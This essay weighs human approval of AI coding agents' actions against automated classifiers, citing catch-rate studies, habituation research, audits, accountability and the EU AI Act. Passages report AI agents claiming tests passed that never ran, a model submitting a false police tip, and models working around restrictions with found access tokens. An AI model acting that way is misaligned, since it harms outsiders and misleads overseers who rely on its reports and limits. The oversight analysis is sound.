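Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other two cells can be calculated by subtraction. The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, and the classifier's was 89.0%.

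The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of those, or 5%. Using both would therefore give a catch rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for a person alone.

The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people too. The correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's is only about 0.09, but it means people catch less than half as many of the classifier's misses as they would if the two were independent. The 5% figure is based on only six cases, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

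A person who reviewed everything the classifier allowed might do even worse than 5%. The classifier would already have removed nearly nine in ten of the dangerous commands, and people are more likely to miss what they rarely see. A person who saw only the commands the classifier was unsure about might do better, but the study didn't test that.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop may be due to habituation, or the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

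Developers might do better or worse in their own work. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But the danger was obvious by design, and the testers knew somebody was evaluating them. Real mistakes by an agent often look like sensible steps in the task, which should make them harder to notice.

The obviousness of the danger also favoured the classifier, which compares each action with what the user asked for, because a dangerous command inserted from outside probably had little to do with the tester's task. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Its article gives no false rejection rates for the study, so the classifier could have caught more dangerous commands just by blocking more actions. This probably explains little of the gap, because the classifier blocked only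 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in an earlier evaluation. The classifier's lead on blatantly dangerous commands is too large for these weaknesses to reverse.

### Dangers that depend on what the user meant

The classifier did less well on real mistakes. In that earlier evaluation, the first Anthropic published, it judged 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. It missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

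Employees had already caught some of the 52 cases by refusing the action. If the classifier missed any of these, the employee caught an error that it would have let through, but Anthropic doesn't report how many such cases there were. The company concluded that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Its August article still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves.

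An independent test found far higher miss rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The automatic checkers approved most of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
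|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |

None of the three blocked a significantly larger share of the out-of-scope actions than of the permitted ones.

In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes to delete another person's files, and the checker approves. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had looked up. Stronger models didn't reliably help. Adding a sentence that stated the rule cut the approval rate for out-of-scope actions from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

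Yang and colleagues didn't test people, but their results suggest where a person could add the most. The user knows whose files they meant, which a classifier often can't find out. A user who reads a prompt about deleting a colleague's files could stop the deletion at once if the prompt shows who owns them. The testers' marginal catch of six commands may therefore understate what users can add on tasks like these, because those commands were dangerous whatever the user had meant.

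### What users approve in practice

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users catch more errors in them. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add, whereas they seldom have a preference about how the agent lists the files in a folder.

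The prompts also cover only part of what agents do. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A language model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

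The percentages don't establish that the classifier prevents more than half of such harm. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have had different habits and projects. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety software flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents work for longer in auto mode, there would be serious harm in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions. Readers can't rule this out without the number of sessions behind each percentage.

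Some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run without anyone being asked to approve them. In manual mode, the broadest of the users' own rules let commands run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends those rules, so the comparison may partly show the effect of switching off bad rules, which a user could do without a classifier.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an erased drive or lost source code. The rest described security attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

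Failures of human review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports, but in most of those, nobody had reviewed the action. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action (some reports belong to both groups). The reports are weak evidence of how often people catch errors, because people who refuse a dangerous command have no damage to report.

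The 31 uninformative prompts, like the request to send report.csv, left out the evidence the reviewer needed. For example, a reviewer may see a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", a routine way to install software, without seeing what the script does.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows users the effects of an agent's actions instead. It holds back the agent's changes until the user has seen which files would change, and it asks before the agent reads sensitive ones. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents themselves noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the damage remained for the user to find, and the test doesn't show how often real users would find it.

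### Reviewing finished code

A person who reviews a pull request can see the code itself and take longer over it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers each received two pieces of agent-written code, each with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks supplied with the task, but the researchers had told the programmers that these checks covered only the basics. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%.

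Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but each of those groups had only six or seven people. The share of defects fixed also rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown participants how their earlier solutions had done. This fits the evidence that planting errors and giving feedback on them helps reviewers, though the participants had also had more practice by then.

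An agent's summary may be a poor guide to where a reviewer should look for errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that agents' closing reports mentioned about 9% of the actions they had taken. A summary has to leave things out, but some reports also claimed things that hadn't happened. One agent reported that all tests had passed although it had run none. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report also tended to describe the plan rather than the work it had done, so a reviewer who had approved the plan would see little sign of the change.

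Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in real reviews. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public software projects, 11,429 reviews in all, over seven months of 2025. Reviewers could approve the changes, request corrections or only comment, and at first most reviews were only comments. From the first tenth of reviewers' experience to the last:

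| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the changes | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The pull requests didn't get smaller over this period, but the median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think the longer wait reflects a growing queue rather than closer reading. They consider habituation the most likely explanation for the pattern as a whole, because reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

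Better agents could produce much the same figures. Suppose a reviewer approves every sound pull request and 10% of the faulty ones, a constant catch rate of 90%. If the share of faulty pull requests drops from 80% to 64%, the approval rate rises from 28% to 42%. If the reviewer comments only on faulty ones, comments fall by 20%, close to the 22% in the study. The agents received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code.

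Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient towards everyone. But the same pattern could appear if only the agents were improving. Approval of agents' code followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is stronger evidence for habituation. However, experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, and developers may also have learned to give their agents better instructions. Planting the same defects early and late in a reviewer's experience would show whether the catch rate falls.

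### Agents that book trips and search the web

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people, who approved or refused every action, blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

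| Unrequested action | People who approved it, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

Not all of these approvals are mistakes. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport, but many people would be glad that it did. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked 68%.

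This is much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but it doesn't show that ordinary users are better reviewers than professional testers. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, the prompts described them in plain language, and supervising the assistant was the participants' only task. Anthropic's testers each had to notice one dangerous command among many routine ones while trying to get coding work done. The result of the approval-screen study by Hossain and colleagues falls in between. Half of the requests in that study were unsafe, and people shown a conventional prompt stopped 45% of those.

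Showing people fewer prompts didn't help in Yan's study. For a second group, a language model approved eight of the actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participants. They blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who decided on every action. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. For most of their rules they chose "ask me" over "allow" or "never", and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

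People also struggle to check an agent's finished work on the web. In the display test from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people judged 73% of a web-browsing agent's answers correctly with the standard display and 77% with the new one. In an earlier study from the same research, people worked alongside the agent and could edit its plan or take over the browser. On one task, which was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

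## Can a checkpoint be worth keeping if it catches few errors?

A checkpoint can be worth keeping even if it catches few errors. Anthropic's testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, and an automatic check would have stopped nearly all of those anyway, so asking a person to approve every command looks like a poor use of time if only catches count. That count leaves out the errors and thefts that people avoid because they expect a review. Victims, managers and courts can also question an approver, and requiring two people to agree makes fraud harder. Sometimes the law requires human oversight whatever its catch rate.

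Suppose a team would make 100 serious errors a year without a checkpoint. The prospect of review prevents 50 of them, and the reviewer catches 10% of the rest. The log shows only five catches, but the checkpoint has stopped 55 errors. A reviewer who deters nobody and catches 10 of the 100 has twice as many catches but provides less than a fifth of the benefit. Testing the reviewers with planted errors wouldn't reveal this difference, because both would catch 10% of them.

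### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured deterrence with a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages. Each was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction began that their project would certainly be audited and that the auditors would present their findings at a public meeting. The other 325 kept the usual 4% chance of an audit.

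Olken measured how much money went missing independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Because some material is always lost during construction, the researchers also built four short test roads to measure the loss without theft.

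About 27.7% of spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain, a reduction of nearly a third. Estimates of the reduction ranged from about five to nine percentage points depending on the method of analysis, and the lowest could be due to chance.

The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits. Auditors had already audited some villages during construction, but the effect there was not significantly different. The threat of an audit, rather than any corrections the auditors ordered, therefore seems to have reduced theft.

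This benefit would have been hard to judge from the auditors' reports. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as improper tendering (38%) or missing receipts (17%). They rarely, if ever, had enough evidence to prosecute.

Officials may have feared their neighbours more than the courts. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending went missing in those villages when an audit was certain. A software reviewer may deter much less if a rejection means ten minutes of rework for the author.

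Some of the corruption may also have changed form. The auditors didn't examine who got the jobs, and relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road if it was certain to be audited. Officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but Olken found some signs of favouritism.

The road programme also had a recurring human checkpoint, a public meeting that had to approve the accounts before a village received the second and third of its three payments. Usually only 30 to 50 people came, most of them from the village elite. Olken sent hundreds of invitations to some villages, which raised attendance by about 40%, and added anonymous comment forms in others. Neither measure clearly reduced missing spending overall. Invitations did reduce missing wages, apparently because workers came to defend their own pay, but materials made up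 most of the roads' cost. An approval step may deter little even when money depends on it, so anyone who claims deterrence as a benefit of a checkpoint needs evidence for that checkpoint.

### Would an AI agent take more care?

The Indonesian result doesn't carry over directly to AI agents, because the village officials could lose their reputations and elections, while an agent can't be fined or fired. But a language model's behaviour depends on its instructions, so telling an agent that a person will review its actions could change how it acts. It might become more careful, or it might leave more errors for the reviewer to catch.

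A developer could easily test this by running the same tasks many times in a test environment, mentioning a reviewer in a random half of the runs, and counting the harmful actions the agent proposes in each half. Stating the limits of the task may work better than mentioning a reviewer. In the study by Yang and colleagues, agents proposed no out-of-scope actions once the request included the relevant rule.

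Reviews could also affect later versions of an agent if its developer uses approvals and rejections in training. But a reviewer who misses most errors would reward flawed work, and the agent might learn to pass review instead of producing sound work.

The people who use agents are easier to deter. A developer who expects a colleague to read the agent's code may give the agent clearer instructions or test the code first. The Indonesian evidence is more relevant here, but it concerns theft, and people can't choose to stop making honest mistakes the way they can choose to stop stealing.

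### Fraud that needs two people

With separation of duties, a clerk who wants to pay a fake supplier has to recruit the approver or deceive them. If a share *k* of approvers would collude and the others catch a share *c* of fraudulent requests, the chance that a request gets through is

*k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *c*).

Suppose 1% of approvers would collude. If the honest ones catch 90% of fraudulent requests, about 11% get through. If they catch 14%, about 86% get through, so a dishonest clerk would usually succeed without an accomplice. Separation of duties therefore isn't a reason to accept a low catch rate for fraud. Its remaining value is that the clerk can't be sure which approver will look closely, and that investigators have a second person to interview.

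Two people may also collude. Olken describes how suppliers could inflate the quantities on a road project's receipts and share the extra money with officials, so paperwork from two parties could still be false.

### Who takes the blame

A patient who receives the wrong drug can ask the doctor who approved it for an explanation, and a licensing board can discipline that doctor. The medical bodies that want physicians to sign off on AI renewals in Utah would keep an accountable doctor for every prescription. Holding that doctor accountable is fair and useful if the doctor could have prevented the harm.

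Often the approver could not have caught the error. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran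 the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the focus on them hid the part played by designers, managers and regulators.

People who approve AI agents' actions can end up in the same position. If a user lets an agent send report.csv to an auditor, and nothing on the screen shows that the file contains raw invoices, the user has formally approved the leak. Holding that user responsible wouldn't prevent the next leak, and might weaken the vendor's reason to improve the screen. It does more good to hold responsible whoever chose what the agent may do and what the approver sees.

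### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act contains one of the best-known legal demands for human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, which includes amendments up to July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
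- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

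None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| High-risk systems | New date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
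| AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before its compliance date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Article 14 also doesn't require a minimum catch rate or a test of overseers with planted errors. A provider could try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a warning and some training, without checking whether either helps. But the word "effectively" leaves room for a stricter reading. The standards, and the guidelines that the European Commission must issue on these requirements, could call for evidence that overseers catch errors. Until they do, a company could comply on paper with a checkpoint that catches almost no errors.

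### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm if people can't provide it. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect. They often accept bad advice and override good advice, and training doesn't eliminate automation bias. The policies then let governments adopt flawed systems by relying on a safeguard that doesn't work.

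In one case, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

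Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated better, but their superiors had chosen a tool that required officers to reject nearly every match it produced.

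Green's pessimism about human reviewers is somewhat too sweeping. Experienced nurses caught more planted errors when a second nurse checked independently, and people approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed them more information. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and accepts that better design could improve oversight.

Green argues more persuasively that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should show evidence that people can oversee it, starting with laboratory tests, and then seek public approval. Under that rule, Utah would have needed such evidence to claim that its prescribing pilot was safe because doctors reviewed every case. Green also objects to some systems, such as police facial recognition, even if they were accurate and well supervised, so a high catch rate would not answer that objection.

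### When other people relax

A checkpoint can also make the people around it less careful, as it apparently did with the less experienced nurses in the double-check simulation.

Something similar may have happened in Indonesia. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on Olken's experiment and found that the measures to involve villagers did substantially reduce missing spending, but only in villages where an audit was not certain. They argue that a credible audit can discourage citizens from monitoring officials. The audits may also have already deterred the thefts that villagers would have prevented. Either way, the audits reduced theft overall, so some relaxation by other monitors may be acceptable in exchange for a strong check.

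If adding a checkpoint makes other people less careful, a weak checkpoint is much more likely than a strong one to let more errors through overall. Suppose authors and automated tests together miss 20 of every 100 errors. The team adds a human reviewer, everyone else becomes slightly less careful, and 25 errors now reach the reviewer. The reviewer has to catch five of them, or 20%, to get back to 20. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, about 22 errors would get through, more than before the team added the reviewer.

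An organisation can look for false assurance by asking managers to estimate a checkpoint's catch rate, then measuring it with realistic planted errors. If managers guess 90% and reviewers catch 20%, the managers have probably approved risks they would otherwise have refused. The organisation can also check whether the team dropped any tests after the checkpoint was introduced.

### Cheaper ways to get the same benefits

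Each benefit claimed for a checkpoint can be tested, and approving every item is seldom the only way to get it.

| Claimed benefit | What would confirm it | What might supply it more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Teams randomly chosen to expect review submit fewer errors than other teams | Random audits with real consequences |
| Protection against fraud | Approvers refuse planted fraudulent requests, including when a senior colleague makes them | A second person only for risky steps, such as changing a supplier's bank details |
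| Responsibility | After an incident, the records show that the approver had the evidence, time and authority to refuse | A named owner who sets the system's limits, and a log of what it did |
| Legal compliance | A law or regulator requires approval of that kind of item | Monitoring and the power to intervene, where the law asks for no more |

A change advisory board that mainly schedules releases might likewise give way to a shared calendar.

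Random audits can deter theft as well as reviewing every item, if the auditors check more carefully. A reviewer who checks every item but catches only 14% of thefts gives a thief a 14% chance of being caught. An auditor who examines one item in six and catches 90% of the thefts among them gives a 15% chance. Even if each audit takes three times as long as a routine approval, auditing takes half the total time. For the deterrent to be as strong, the thief must be unable to predict which items the auditor will pick, and the penalty must be as serious as it would be if every item were reviewed.

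The Indonesian audits cost about $366 per village, including villagers' time, and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the reduction at a much lower cost, but the experiment compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%. It also lasted for just one project. Over several years, officials might learn to bribe the auditors, so Olken suggests rotating them frequently.

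## When may an AI agent act alone, and when should approval stay?

Asking a person to approve an AI agent's actions takes a little time on every action and occasionally prevents a loss. A team that can roughly estimate both can work out whether the losses prevented justify the time. Deterrence, accountability and any legal duty to keep a person involved are additional reasons for a checkpoint.

### What one approval is worth

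An item contains an error with probability *p*, and the reviewer catches the error with probability *c*. A share *m* of the catches are marginal, meaning that no other check would have made them. If an error does harm worth *h* on average, review saves *pcmh* per item. Each review also costs *k*, mostly the reviewer's time and the delay. With probability (1 − *p*)*f*, the reviewer rejects a sound item, which costs *d*. The value of reviewing one item is therefore

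*p*·*c*·*m*·*h* − *k* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*d*.

Here are two invented cases, a routine command and a production change (a change to a live system). In both, there is no other check (*m* = 1) and the reviewer never rejects a sound item (*f* = 0). The reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, and review takes half a minute for the routine command and 15 minutes for the production change.

| | Routine command | Production change |
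|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *p* | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harm of an error, *h* | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of a review, *k* | $0.50 | $15 |
| What review saves per item | $0.68 if *c* is 13.6%; $0.25 if *c* is 5% | $500 if *c* is 50% |
| Catch rate at which review breaks even | 10% | 1.5% |

The two catch rates for the routine command are the overall rate for Anthropic's testers and their rate after 50 or more prompts. Review gains 18 cents per command at the overall rate and loses 25 cents at the later one. For the production change, review is worth the money even if the reviewer has a low catch rate.

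The routine case is sensitive to small changes. If the reviewer rejects 2% of sound commands and each rejection wastes $10 of time, review costs another 20 cents per command, which eliminates the gain. An automatic check on the same commands has a much larger effect. Anthropic's classifier missed only six of the testers' 143 catches, so *m* would be about 4% and review would save 3 cents per command instead of 68. For the production change, review would still be worth its cost unless *m* fell below 3%.

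A negative value means that this review isn't worth its cost, but the agent may still be too dangerous to run unchecked. Without any check, the routine command has an expected loss of $5 per run. A reviewer who catches 5% of errors lowers that to $4.75, and an automatic check that catches 89% lowers it to $0.55. A team that drops the approval step here should replace it with a better safeguard.

The product *pc* is the share of items on which the reviewer catches a real error. A team can count these catches in its own log once somebody has confirmed which rejections were justified. It can therefore estimate what a checkpoint saves without knowing how many errors the reviewer misses, but it needs that number to judge how the agent would do alone.

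### Deming's rule

Factories faced a similar choice with parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from *Out of the Crisis*, by the statistician W. Edwards Deming. Under this rule, a factory divides the cost of inspecting a part by the cost of repairing the finished product if the part is bad. It inspects every part if the share of bad parts is above that ratio, and none if the share is below it.

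In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would save money only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so testing them all wasted about $18 on each 60-circuit television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. Mistakes occurred in one transaction in 1,000, twice the break-even rate, so checking every transaction was cheapest.

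This is the formula above with a perfect inspector (*c* = 1, *m* = 1 and *f* = 0), which leaves *ph* − *k*. The answer is all or none because every part has the same expected value. If inspecting one part saves money, inspecting every part saves the most. The rule relies on four assumptions:

- The decision concerns only one kind of part.
- The maker tests the finished product before it leaves.
- A bad part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does.
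- Replacement parts are available.

The share of bad parts also has to be stable, so even a factory that stops inspecting must look at some parts from time to time.

These assumptions often don't hold for AI agents. Nobody tests an agent's email before it reaches a customer, so the harm may far exceed the cost of a repair. Actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as when an agent copies invoices into a file and then sends it. An agent's actions also differ greatly in risk, so a team should apply the rule to each kind of action separately. Human reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer caught every error, reviewing the routine command would be worthwhile when more than one in 10,000 is wrong, but if the reviewer catches only 5% of errors, the threshold rises to one in 500.

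### When the error rate and the harm are guesses

A team that has just started using an agent doesn't know *p*, the share of routine commands that are wrong. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that *p* is one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The average, weighted by those chances, is about 1.1 in 1,000. At a 13.6% catch rate, review then saves about 74 cents per command on average, which is more than it costs, even though it will probably turn out to cost more than it saves.

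When *p* is uncertain, it makes sense to begin with approval and audit the agent's commands to learn more. If a thorough audit of 300 commands finds no errors, the chance that the team has the bad agent falls below 1%, and review then saves only about 11 cents per command, so uncertainty about *p* is a poor reason to keep approval forever.

Past losses can mislead a team about *h*. Suppose 99% of faulty production changes cost $1,000 each and 1% cost $10 million, an average of about $101,000. A team that examines its last 50 faulty changes has a 61% chance of finding none of the expensive ones. It would then estimate *h* at $1,000 and conclude that a $15 review prevents an average of $5 in losses, when it really prevents about $505. A team should therefore consider the cost of the worst plausible error as well as its past losses.

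Averages are also a poor guide when a single failure could kill somebody or end the business. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of destroying a company's data and backups each time it runs a certain command, and runs it 25,000 times a year, the chance of losing them within the year is about 22%. If that loss ends the business, savings on the other runs can't make up for it. A payment that a reviewer wrongly delays can usually go out the next day, but one sent by mistake may never be recovered. When harm can't be undone, it makes sense to use the high end of the plausible range for both *p* and *h*.

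### Alternatives to approving every item

| Alternative | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block some actions outright | Prevents those errors | Also stops useful actions; the agent may try another route |
| Make actions reversible | Lowers *h* | Can't recall a secret or a message somebody has read |
| Automated review | Catches errors at little cost per item | Often can't tell what the user meant |
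| Approve plans | One decision replaces many | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Sample afterwards | Cuts the cost of review | Stops nothing beforehand |

Blocking suits actions that the agent rarely needs to take. Anthropic's classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Blocks work best when the agent lacks the means to act. An agent with a read-only password can't delete a database, even if it ignores an instruction not to.

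Making an action reversible can reduce losses more than requiring approval for it. If 1% of production changes are faulty and engineers can undo them quickly enough to cut the cost of each fault from $100,000 to $1,000, the expected loss per change falls from $1,000 to $10. A reviewer who catches 50% of faults would only have halved it. Once changes are reversible, adding that reviewer would save $5 per change but cost $15. This works only if somebody notices the fault quickly and the team has tested the rollback. Teams can do something similar by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or keeping deleted files for a month.

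*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into 12 classes, mainly by how reversible they are. Reading data and drafting text come first. Messages to outsiders are hard to reverse, and sending money or filing a report with a regulator is irreversible. The last classes, such as changing permissions or creating further agents, can make later errors worse. On this measure alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads data is safer than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with a single click. Hsu and colleagues add that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier.

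An automated reviewer can check every action without tiring, and a developer can improve it for all users at once. The safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. However, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns against leaving risk ratings to a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the request. Hostile text could cause the model to rate a dangerous action as safe, so AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision. Fixed rules are harder to trick, but they can't interpret an ambiguous request, so it makes sense to have rules block the worst actions and a classifier judge the rest.

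Approving a plan lets a person judge the purpose of the work, which is often unclear from single commands. Since agents drop or change planned steps, software should ask for approval again when an action goes beyond the plan. Standing permissions raise a similar problem, and AWS advises limiting each one to a specific command or resource and never approving all future actions of a given type.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

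The formula can also go wrong if *h* includes only the losses of whoever runs the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which the company's models affected other organisations' websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it submitted a tip claiming that it might have seen somebody matching the description, although the page contained no description.

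Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip marked as spam and that it had never reached them.

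Anthropic described the impact of the cases it had found as minimal, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. For the company, submitting one form among many was trivial and probably did it almost no harm until the incident became public. The harm from a false lead would have fallen on investigators and a grieving family. A team should therefore include harm to outsiders in *h*, and shouldn't rely on outsiders' spam filters to stop its errors.

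A person approving each form might have caught the invented tip if the approval prompt had shown its text. But a block on submitting forms to other people's websites would have stopped the tip without anyone having to notice it. Anthropic has since imposed a much broader block by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A later review found the tip, but far too late to withdraw it before the police could have acted on it.

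Other cases in the same report show why blocks need enforcement. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. Because a blocked agent may look for another way to the same result, repeated blocked attempts are a good reason to stop it and call a person. Anthropic also says that its new tooling blocked all the cases in the report. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases when it tested the tooling, so the test is only weak evidence that the tooling would block new kinds of workarounds.

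### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Deming's rule requires a known, stable error rate. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a quality engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for production lines where the rate is unknown or may change:

1. Inspect every item until a set number in a row are sound, for example 100.
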